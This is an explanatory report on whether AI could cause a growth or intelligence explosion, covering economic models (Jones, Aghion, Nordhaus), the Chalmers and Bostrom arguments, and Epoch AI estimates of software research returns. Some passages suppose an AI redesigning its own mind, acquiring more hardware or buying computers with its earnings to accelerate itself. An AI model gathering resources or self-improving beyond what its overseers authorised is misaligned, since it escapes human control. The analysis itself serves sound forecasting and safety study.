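If g is above λn/β, it falls, and if it is below, it rises, so it settles at λn/β. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, the example gives 0.5 × 4%, or 2% a year, for as long as that growth continues. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, derives the same result for λ = 1.

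This limits what policy can do. Suppose a government doubles the share of people who do research. Growth jumps from 2% to 2.8% and then gradually returns to 2%, and technology ends up about 41% more advanced than it would have been. In a companion paper from 1995, Jones concluded that conventional government policies do not affect the long-run growth rate. Exponential growth also cannot continue once the number of researchers stops growing.

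Setting β to 0 gives the older models, in which technology grows at the rate δL^λ. Jones calls their growth explosive when the population rises, but it has no singularity. Because L grows exponentially, technology is a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's equation with its growing budget. With a fixed number of researchers, a singularity requires β to be below 0, meaning that ideas become easier to find. Jones based his case against the older models on evidence from the twentieth century. He acknowledges that Kremer's much longer record fits them, but adds that it fits his own model too.

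### Reinvested capital

Researchers also use laboratories and computers, which an economy can accumulate by saving. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, worked out what this changes. Keep the number of people fixed, let K be the amount of capital, and suppose that people always save the same share of output and turn it into new capital. Then

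dA/dt = bK^mA^(1−β)

dK/dt = aK^αA^(1−α)

where a and b are constants. The exponent m measures how strongly research responds to capital, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, does the same for the production of goods.

Neither equation has a singularity by itself. If capital is fixed, technology grows more slowly than an exponential, because 1 − β is below 1. If technology is fixed, so does capital, because each extra machine adds less to output when the number of workers stays the same. But better technology raises output, part of the output becomes capital, and the capital speeds up research. In steady growth, capital rises by 1% whenever technology does. Replacing K with A in the first equation then gives an exponent of 1 − β + m, which is above 1 if

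m > β

Sandberg reports this condition as θ + β > 1, where his θ is 1 − β in this report's notation and his β is m. The condition means that capital must help research more than the growing scarcity of ideas hinders it.

For example, if β is 0.5, m is 0.75 and α is 1/3, then close to the singularity technology rises 362-fold each time the remaining time halves, and capital rises 128-fold. Capital falls behind because it takes time to accumulate. This lag weakens the feedback, so technology grows as if its returns exponent were about 1.12 instead of 1.25, but the singularity remains. If m were 0.25, there would be no singularity however much people saved.

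### Two types of growth explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones connect these exponents to AI. They divide production and research into many tasks and treat AI as the latest technology that lets machines take over more of them from people. In one version of their model, the exponent on capital is the share of tasks that machines do.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth is super-exponential, with growth rates that rise without limit but are finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which is a finite-time singularity. They take Kurzweil to be predicting Type I and Vinge Type II, although Vinge's wording fits either. They also associate Good with infinite intelligence in finite time, which he never mentioned. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic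 growth under transformative AI*, use the same two types and list milder possibilities, including a permanently higher growth rate and a lower or even negative one.

Type I growth can arise if machines do every task in making goods, while technology keeps improving at a constant rate g for some outside reason. Output is then A times K, without the diminishing returns that a fixed number of workers would cause, and

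growth rate of output = g + sA − d

where s is the share of output that people save and d the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose that g is 2%, s is 20%, d is 5% and A starts at 0.3. Output grows by 3% in the first year, but the rate is 9% after 35 years, 21% after 69 and 45% after 104. It has no upper limit, yet it is finite on every date because A is.

Type II growth can arise if machines do every research task. In that case m = 1, so the condition for a singularity, m > β, requires only that β is below 1. Automating research differs from automating goods production because machines that do research help produce the ideas that make it possible to build more machines, whereas machines that make goods do not affect how fast technology improves.

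Machines may not even have to do everything. Let α be their share of the tasks in making goods and m their share in research, and suppose that output is proportional to AK^α. In the long run, 1% better technology supports 1/(1−α)% more capital, and 1% more capital supports m/β% better technology. If the product of these two numbers is above 1, a gain in technology returns larger than it started, and the result is a singularity:

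m/((1−α)β) > 1

This condition is easier to meet than m > β because technology here makes both capital and labour more productive. If machines do the same share of tasks in both sectors, the condition sets a minimum for that share.

| β | Effect on technology's growth rate when the stock of ideas doubles and research effort stays the same | Share of tasks that machines must exceed |
|---|---|---|
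| 0.5 | falls by 29% | 1/3 |
| 1 | falls by half | 1/2 |
| 2 | falls by three quarters | 2/3 |
| 4 | falls by 94% | 4/5 |

The result still holds, but Charles Jones has since marked the last step of the published proof as wrong. He credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct proof and links to another, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, that he calls elegant.

### Tasks that only people can do

The table depends on the assumption that enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work. Economists measure how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is exactly 1 in the table. Suppose machines do half of the tasks in research and people do the other half, and the amount of human work stays the same while the machines' work multiplies.

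| Machine work, compared with the start | Research output, elasticity 0.5 | Research output, elasticity 1 | Research output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | just under 2 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| no limit | 2 | no limit | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the project is like a plane trip in which getting to the airport takes half the time, so a faster plane can at most halve the total. When the elasticity is below 1, the tasks left to people eventually determine the pace, and a singularity requires machines to do every task.

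Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 the natural case for research. Above 1, researchers would not be necessary, and ordinary saving would produce a singularity under fairly general conditions, even without further automation. This is a reasonable argument about the past, since capital has accumulated for centuries without producing a singularity. It is less decisive about AI, which may be able to replace researchers in ways that microscopes and calculators could not.

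Partial automation can replace the population growth that Jones's equation needs, without causing an explosion of either type. If machines take over 2% of the research tasks that people still do each year, the same researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, this has the same effect as a 4% annual rise in their number. If β is 0.8 and λ is 1, technology then grows by 5% a year with no increase in the number of people. After a century, people still do about 13% of the tasks.

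The same reasoning applies if intelligence itself explodes. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI whose ability at cognitive tasks follows the hyperbolic equation. Output still need not become infinite, because growing food or generating power also takes physical work, so the AI would have to improve the technology for physical tasks as well. They write that this technology explodes too if its rate of change is proportional to any positive power of the AI's ability, but that is slightly too strong. If ability is 1/(1 − t) and physical technology improves at a rate equal to the square root of ability, physical technology gains only 2 units between t = 0 and t = 1, when ability becomes infinite.

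Physical laws could also set a firm limit on growth. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits further gains. Aghion and colleagues point out that economic growth did not accelerate as computers improved. They also give two reasons why ideas might become harder to find. First, people need ever longer to learn what others already know, though an AI that absorbs more knowledge might avoid this. Second, the easy discoveries have already been made. AI might be a better fisherman, they write, but "it would not change what is in the pond".

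Their appendix adds a bottleneck that comes from incentives rather than technical limits. If each innovation still requires some human research and a better one displaces it almost immediately, the people who fund that research earn nothing from it, so they stop funding it and growth tapers off. This assumes that they fund research for private profit, so a government or a company improving its own AI might continue anyway.

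### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus searched US statistics for signs of an explosion. The crucial quantity is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between information technology and everything else. If it is above 1, spending shifts towards the fastest-improving part of the economy, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, even very rapid progress in computing eventually makes no difference to growth.

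Nordhaus's "Singularity" is of Type I, meaning that output growth rises without limit but remains finite. In his model, the productivity of information capital improves at a constant rate. He dates the Singularity's arrival to the point when the economy grows by more than 20% a year. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and productivity improving by 10% a year, growth "goes off the charts after about 70 years".

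Nordhaus derived one test from how consumers spend and six from how firms produce.

| Expected sign of an approaching explosion | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods with the fastest-falling prices | The share fell slightly overall, 1929–2012 | negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014 and declined slightly | negative |
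| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | positive |
| Capital goods become cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | negative |
| Capital grows quickly relative to output | The ratio fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | positive |
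| Wage growth accelerates | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | negative |

Even the two positive results implied a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of all income. If capital's share keeps rising as it has since 2000, it will reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital implies a wait of more than a century. Nordhaus published the paper in a journal in 2021, and *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about that version, says the tests rule out a singularity before 2100.

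The tests are good evidence that no such acceleration was under way in the early 2010s, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century. The data come from a period when computers replaced people in relatively few tasks, and a machine that can do most of a researcher's job may change the elasticity. Straight-line extrapolations are also poorly suited to testing a hypothesis about acceleration. In Nordhaus's own simulation, several decades pass before growth looks unusual.

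Charles Jones returned to the question in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). He notes that US growth has been steady at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, but thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise it. He expects weak links to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

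### The objection that infinite knowledge is impossible

Some economists would exclude models with a singularity before looking at any data. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen made the argument, mentioned earlier, in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge* (2007) that knowledge can only grow exponentially, because it must not reach infinity at a future date or zero at a past one. They take the first condition from the growth theorist Robert Solow.

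According to a review of their paper, the standard equations meet both of these conditions only in special cases, so a plausible history of knowledge is a "probability-zero event". Jones's equation with a fixed number of researchers fails too. In the earlier example, technology rises in a straight line by 0.02 a year from a level of 1, so it was zero 50 years before the start. Hardly anyone would reject the equation for that, since it describes a period when research already existed. Likewise, a future singularity is not enough reason to reject a model, since the model may describe only the period before it. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, shows that exponential growth always depends on some parameter having exactly the right value, so it is not a safe default either.

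Johansen and Sornette answer the objection with an example from physics. They write that singularities are "always mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena". Their example is a coin spinning on a table, which in the idealised equations makes infinitely many rotations in a finite time. Friction stops a real coin abruptly, but until then it speeds up as the equations predict. Sandberg notes that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which mark the limits of those theories. He concludes that a growth model should be judged by how well it fits the past and present, more than by whether it breaks down in the future.

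This preserves the model, but it no longer predicts infinity, and the prediction that replaces it can be too flexible. Johansen and Sornette fitted curves with singularities to world population, economic output and stock prices, and dated the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years. Population growth had already been slowing since about 1970, but they interpreted this as the rounding-off expected near a singularity, because 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years in their data.

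Closeness to 2052 should be measured by how many times the remaining time has halved, rather than in years, because each halving multiplies the population on such a curve by the same factor. The remaining time halved 4.6 times between the year 0 and 1970, and would have had to halve another 6.4 times to shrink to one year. Population therefore left the curve with more than half of these halvings still to come. Counting such an early departure as confirmation would make it hard to say what evidence could count against the model.

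The comparison with gravity has a similar weakness. Physicists have tested gravity across a very wide range of conditions, so they know much about where the theory works. A growth model fitted to one stretch of history hasn't been tested at higher levels, and may fail long before its singularity. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, people still do half of the research tasks, and the machines can't raise research output enough to double it.

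## Whether Good's premises support an explosion, 2010 to 2014

Good's argument is about a machine that surpasses its designers at design, whereas the economists' models treat machines as extra workers or capital. Between 2010 and 2014, several philosophers and AI researchers examined his argument directly. Chalmers rebuilt it as three premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for a superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

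1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument can succeed even if progress is far slower than in Solomonoff's equation. Each premise also allows for "defeaters", such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system. Chalmers thinks lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle.

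The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer, isn't extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, since builders can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. This makes the second premise plausible, but a method that people can extend once may still stop yielding improvements a few steps later.

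The third premise is Good's step from each machine to the next. Good did not say how large the improvements would be, so Chalmers adds a "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that the best machine people can design is 10% more intelligent than they are. According to the thesis, this first machine can design a second that is 10% more intelligent than the best people can design, and so 10% more intelligent than the first machine. The same reasoning applies to every later machine.

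Chalmers also restates the argument without relying on general intelligence. This version needs only some ability that improves itself in this way, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. He considers it an open question which abilities would rise. For example, programming skill could explode while skill at making peace hardly changed.

### Equal generations and faster ones

If every generation takes the same time, the proportionality thesis implies exponential growth. Chalmers suggests that a hundredfold increase in intelligence might count as superintelligence. The next table shows how long that increase takes if the first generation lasts two years.

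| Gain per generation | Generations needed | Time, constant speed | Time, speed doubles every generation | Time, speed stops rising at 128 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 | 926 years | just under 4 years | 11.1 years |
| 10% | 49 | 98 years | just under 4 years | 4.6 years |
| 100% | 7 | 14 years | 3.97 years | 3.97 years |

At constant speed, even more-than-proportional gains cannot produce a singularity, because a finite time contains only finitely many generations and each machine has a finite level. In the fourth column, infinitely many generations fit into four years, as in the series that Chalmers quoted from Yudkowsky. The last column has no singularity, because each round takes about six days from the eighth generation on. Yet with gains of 10%, the hundredfold increase arrives only eight months later than if speed kept doubling. A limited increase in speed is therefore enough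 for most of what Chalmers needs.

He also needs the thesis to hold only for a limited number of generations, perhaps fewer than 100, and does not expect it to hold to infinity. But it has to hold quite closely over that range. In his own example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, which raises intelligence by only 21% in total. If the gains shrink more slowly, from 10% to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% and so on, intelligence has no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10^19 generations.

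### Insiders, outsiders and infinity

Thinking can also get faster without getting any more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, his 2012 response to Chalmers, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion and asked who would notice. He imagined a society of minds running on computers that keep getting faster. To people outside, everything in that society speeds up until they can no longer follow it. If the simulated surroundings speed up too, the minds inside notice no change in their own society, because they still do the same amount of thinking in each simulated year. They do see the outside world slow down.

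That series therefore reaches a singularity in four years only on an outside clock. On the designers' own clock, every doubling of speed takes two years, so growth is exponential and the singularity never arrives. In Chalmers's combined example, the designers would see a new generation every two years, each 10% more intelligent than the last, which they might not call an explosion. Anything they needed from outside would arrive very slowly by their clock. A mind running a million times faster than a person would wait more than 2,700 of its own years for the result of a one-day experiment.

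Outside observers could also mistake steady progress for an explosion. Sandberg describes a sketch by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises at a steady pace from a very low start. People are bad at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than they are, so they see almost no progress until the machines cross the narrow human range, and then they see a sudden jump. Steady progress would be enough to fulfill Good's prediction that machines leave people far behind.

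Few of the writers in this debate expected anything to become infinite. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" and puts Good and Yudkowsky under "intelligence explosion", Kurzweil under "accelerating change" and Vinge under "prediction horizon". Another of the nine is the moment when progress starts to slow down. The only possible proponent of infinite progress he finds is the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe. The minds inside that universe would never experience its end, because their own time would go on forever. Sandberg also classifies Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations as cases of infinite progress, but Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity.

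Chalmers calls Good's process a singularity whether or not speed and intelligence go to infinity, and reserves a "very strict sense" of the word for cases where they do. In his 2012 reply to his critics, he defines a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence. According to IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Good's idea was more about how the explosion begins than about its extent or later speed.

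### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

If infinity is not the issue, the question is how much each gain in intelligence contributes to the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He distinguishes it from a general economic speed-up, which economists could already model. In a model by Robin Hanson, for example, computers run copies of human brains and the economy doubles within months, but no worker is smarter than a person or tries to design a smarter worker.

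To explain why the size of the return matters, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so their number doubled in about 1,160 generations. This took two minutes, because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge with a delay. If the other neutrons alone had given the same return, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth is exponential in both cases, as it is for any fixed return above 1, but the time per generation differs, and this determines whether anyone can react.

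Yudkowsky uses the reactor only as an illustration. He then sets out three positions on the returns for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain requires exponentially more work. An effort w improves the system by log w, and reinvesting this gives log(w + log w), which is hardly more. If w is 1,000, the first two results are 6.908 and 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", a view he roughly attributes to Hanson, AI gradually takes over more of the world's research. No single system matters much compared with the whole economy, which grows exponentially at a rising but manageable rate.
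- In an "intelligence explosion", the view he defends, a system improves its own software or acquires more hardware without having to wait for new chip factories. By the time it has used up these improvements, it is intelligent enough to find others.

His main evidence for the third position comes from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the later improvements do not seem to have been exponentially harder. He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. He also considers computer chess, Moore's law and brain size. *New report*, a post announcing the paper, raises the complication that part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees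 may come from a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge, which later designers could not repeat.

Yudkowsky did not calculate a growth curve from this evidence. Fermi knew enough about uranium to predict that the reaction would sustain itself once the pile had between 56 and 57 layers. Nobody had a comparable theory of thinking from which to predict the point at which an AI would start to improve itself, or when that would happen. Yudkowsky hoped to answer the rougher question of whether returns are below 1, slightly above it or far above it. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it.

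### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put effort and difficulty into one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Thorstad explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. With these definitions, the formula is true of any process, including one that slows down, so a prediction requires further assumptions about how the two quantities change as intelligence rises.

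For optimization power, Bostrom supposes that the system contributes in proportion to its intelligence, on top of a constant effort from people. Let intelligence, I, be 1 when the two contributions are equal, so that the total effort is 1 + I. Let recalcitrance, R, also be 1 at that point. Then

dI/dt = c(1 + I)/R

The constant c determines how fast I grows. Bostrom sets it by supposing that the system's capacity doubles every 18 months before the system helps improve itself. That makes c equal to (ln 2)/18 per month, or about 3.9%. The table starts at I = 1 and gives results for four assumptions about recalcitrance.

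| Recalcitrance | Time for intelligence to double | Time to rise a thousandfold | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = I | 15.4 months | 2,150 years | never |
| R = 1 | 10.5 months | 13.5 years | never |
| R = 1/√I | 8.8 months | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| R = 1/I | 7.5 months | just under 18 months | 18 months |

The second and fourth rows are Bostrom's cases. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, because the rate of change rises in proportion to the system's own effort. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = cI(1 + I), which approaches the hyperbolic equation as I grows. Moravec reached the same equation in 1999 when he combined people's work with that of computers.

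The third row shows that a singularity does not require recalcitrance to fall as quickly as Bostrom assumes. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I^q, the returns exponent approaches 1 + q, so any positive q is enough. A logarithmic fall is too slow because it leads to double exponential growth, which stays finite at any finite time.

The first row follows *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), in which Benthall objects that improvements may become harder to find as intelligence rises. If this difficulty, called recalcitrance, rises in proportion to intelligence, it offsets the system's growing effort and growth becomes linear. Benthall's claim that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance is too strong, because Thorstad notes that Bostrom expects diminishing returns from improving brain emulations.

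Benthall tests the idea on prediction, a skill that most intelligent behaviour requires. A system that predicts by updating probabilities can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or collecting better data. But its calculations can't be better than perfectly accurate, its hardware limits its speed, and it can't improve its starting assumptions without evidence. Only data has no obvious limit, and the system has to get it from the outside world. This is a good argument against unlimited growth through thinking alone. It is weaker against a large but finite explosion, because Benthall does not estimate how far existing systems are from these limits.

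### Diminishing returns and extra computers

Recalcitrance combines the difficulty of making discoveries with the amount that each discovery adds to intelligence. A toy model separates them. Let D be the stock of discoveries, which grows at a rate equal to the system's intelligence, and let intelligence depend on the stock:

dD/dt = I, with I = D^a

When a is 1, every discovery adds equally to intelligence and growth is exponential. When a is below 1, later discoveries add less, and intelligence follows the power-law equation with a returns exponent of 2 − 1/a. The exponent is 1/2 when a is 2/3, 0 when a is 1/2, and −1 when a is 1/3, so growth is slower than exponential in all three cases.

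In this version the system always runs on the same hardware. Now suppose that it also earns money and buys more computers, each running another copy. Let H be the number of computers, and let research and earnings both rise in proportion to H and I:

dD/dt = HI

dH/dt = HI

If D and H both start at 1, they stay equal, because they always grow at the same speed. Putting D in place of H gives dD/dt = D^(1+a), which has a singularity for every positive a.

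| Intelligence as a function of discoveries | Time to rise a hundredfold, fixed hardware | Time to rise a hundredfold, reinvested earnings | Time to reach infinity, reinvested earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4.6 | 0.99 | 1 |
| D^(2/3) | 27 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| D^(1/2) | 198 | 1.98 | 2 |
| D^(1/3) | 15,000 | 2.97 | 3 |
| 1 + ln D | about 10^41 | 4.6 | never |

The mechanism resembles the reinvested capital in the economists' models. Even severe diminishing returns do not prevent a singularity, as long as intelligence rises as some power of the number of discoveries. In the last row, intelligence rises only with the logarithm of that number, and reinvestment produces Moravec's double exponential.

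However, the system has to buy many more computers. In the row for D^(1/3), a hundredfold increase in intelligence requires a million times as many computers as at the start. In the last row, it requires about 10^43 times as many. Factories would have to deliver them as fast as the money came in, and a million copies would have to do research without duplicating one another's work. If the hardware supply grows more slowly than the money, it limits growth, and the result lies between the two versions. Much of the growth would then happen over the years it takes to build factories and power plants, rather than the hours or days of Bostrom's fastest scenario.

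### Reasons for more than proportional returns

Exponential growth, as in Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance, requires returns that stay proportional, while a singularity requires returns that are more than proportional at every level. Chalmers suggests that a 10% increase in intelligence might well produce a gain much larger than 10% in the next generation. He argues that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in results, because Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and still did not design computers. The example also includes no ratio to compare with 10%, so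 although it shows that talent matters, we can't tell from it whether returns are more or less than proportional.

Bostrom gives a more specific reason for assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. If constant effort doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months, then each unit of intelligence must take less effort than the last, in exactly this proportion. The argument is valid, but it assumes that effort was constant and that intelligence really doubled. Thorstad rejects both assumptions. He cites an economic study that found that the research effort needed to double hardware capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

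This correction matters less than Thorstad suggests, because the effort needed for a doubling differs from the effort needed to add one unit. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million-fold over the period, and the number added each year rose by the same factor. Effort rose 18-fold, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. If transistor counts measured intelligence, recalcitrance would have fallen roughly as 1/I^0.8. If the system also contributed effort in proportion to its intelligence, the returns exponent would be about 1.8, still well above 1.

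Thorstad's other, stronger objection is that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence. He doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If those scores measure intelligence, recalcitrance has risen. But every 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether the history of computing supports Bostrom's assumption therefore depends on the scale used.

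Bostrom also points to improvements that a new human-level system could make quickly, such as reading a whole library or moving to more hardware. A comment in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, objects that developers would probably have already used them to reach human level. These are also one-off gains, which could raise a system several levels quickly but don't change how strongly each later level contributes to the next.

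Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution supports a weaker conclusion than a singularity. Natural selection did not itself become more intelligent, so steady progress under roughly steady selection would suggest that recalcitrance did not rise much. Letting the system contribute to its own design would then give roughly exponential growth. Deriving a singularity would require showing that the gains became larger on some numerical scale, which fossils cannot establish. Yudkowsky calls the comparison between species "incredibly oversimplified". His point that an AI could redesign its own mind is a good reason to expect feedback, but it does not establish how strong that feedback would be.

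The strongest reason to expect more than proportional returns is that two kinds of improvement can multiply each other. In the toy model, better software makes each computer more productive, while the earnings buy more computers. Chalmers's combination of speed and intelligence is similar because each design is better and also takes less time. In both cases, the exponent above 1 follows from separate, fairly ordinary assumptions. But both need hardware that keeps growing or getting faster, which the proportionality thesis does not imply. With fixed hardware, better software would have to be enough alone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* later estimated that it probably is, because software has likely improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

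## Estimates for AI research, 2024 to 2026

Whether software alone can drive an explosion depends on the sizes of λ and β in AI research, and Good and the early modellers had no data on either. Since 2024, researchers have estimated the ratio of the two from the history of chess programs, image recognition and language models. Most estimates are close to the threshold for a singularity, and their error ranges include it.

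### Better software as extra researchers

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software. The amount of research labour, L, is then the computing power available to run them, C, times their efficiency, A, which is the research work they do per unit of computing power:

L = CA

If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord puts this into Jones's equation, dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β), where λ measures how output rises with parallel effort and β how fast new ideas become harder to find:

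dA/dt = δ(CA)^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, δC^λ is constant and the returns exponent p is 1 + λ − β, so efficiency reaches infinity in finite time only if λ is greater than β. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent was 1 − β. Replacing them with software that benefits from its own progress adds λ to it.

The date also depends on the initial growth rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that AI software becomes three times as efficient every year, a continuous growth rate of 110%. The next table assumes that growth starts at this rate when AI takes over the research.

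| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns exponent | 1.3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Time for efficiency to rise tenfold | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Time to rise a thousandfold | 2.7 years | 6.3 years | 9.1 years |
| Time to rise a millionfold | 2.99 years | 12.6 years | 27 years |
| Time to reach infinity | 3.03 years | never | never |

If the switch to AI researchers itself tripled the growth rate, every time in the table would be a third as long.

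Ord stresses that this is an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and not of intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He regards the equation as something of a lower bound, since they could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That is reasonable if the first AI researchers are already good at research. But Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have little impact on the world. They also think it unclear how the result would change if A stood for intelligence, because cleverer researchers might achieve far more, but intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency.

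### Estimating the ratio of λ to β

λ is greater than β when λ/β is above 1. Writers call this ratio the returns to research effort and often label it r, the letter Ord uses for the exponent. The ratio is easier to estimate than λ or β separately. In steady growth, technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so dividing one growth rate by the other gives the ratio.

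Three researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compared this shortcut with fuller statistical methods in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). In the US economy from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so the shortcut gives 0.27, while their fuller method gives 0.25. If AI research were like research in general, it would be far below the threshold.

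Erdil and colleagues' best software data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers have logged their improvements since 2013. They converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day. With 255 data points, they could estimate both exponents, getting 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. The ratio of λ to β is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If AI research had these values, the returns exponent would be 0.92, too low for a singularity, but the ratio is little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1.

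The shortcut is badly wrong here. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the shortcut gives a ratio of 2.4. But it works only once growth has settled, and with the fitted values, a 23% rise in testing could sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency. Efficiency grew much faster partly because of a jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network.

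For four other kinds of software, the team had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject. They then took a wide range of possible values and used Bayesian statistics to estimate which were more likely, given the average.

| Software | Data on progress | Central estimate of λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
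| Stockfish | 255 readings, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | about 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | doubling every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | doubling every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | doubling every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | doubling every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

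The ranges are narrower than one might expect, given that each comes from a single number. Before seeing any data, the team allowed values of λ/β from about 0.03 to 37.5. But they also chose starting assumptions that made steady growth typical, which pulls the results towards the shortcut. The shortcut gives 1.45 for computer vision, for example, almost the same as the full calculation. But the shortcut was wrong by a factor of almost three for Stockfish, the only one of the five programs with enough data to check it.

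Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, therefore gives the most weight to chess. It concludes that a ratio above 1 is very plausible but that the data are not strong evidence for a singularity from software alone. The computer vision figure also calls for caution because it measures how efficiently a model trains, whereas L = CA concerns how efficiently it runs.

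Eth and Davidson were more confident in a March 2025 piece for Forethought. They concluded that efficiency has likely grown faster than research effort, measured by the number of human researchers. They inferred that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months on the same hardware. Davidson and Tom Houlden later ran a simulation with a median λ/β of 1.2. In that simulation, three years of AI progress in a single year was somewhat more likely than not, but the probability of more than ten years of progress in one year was only about 20%.

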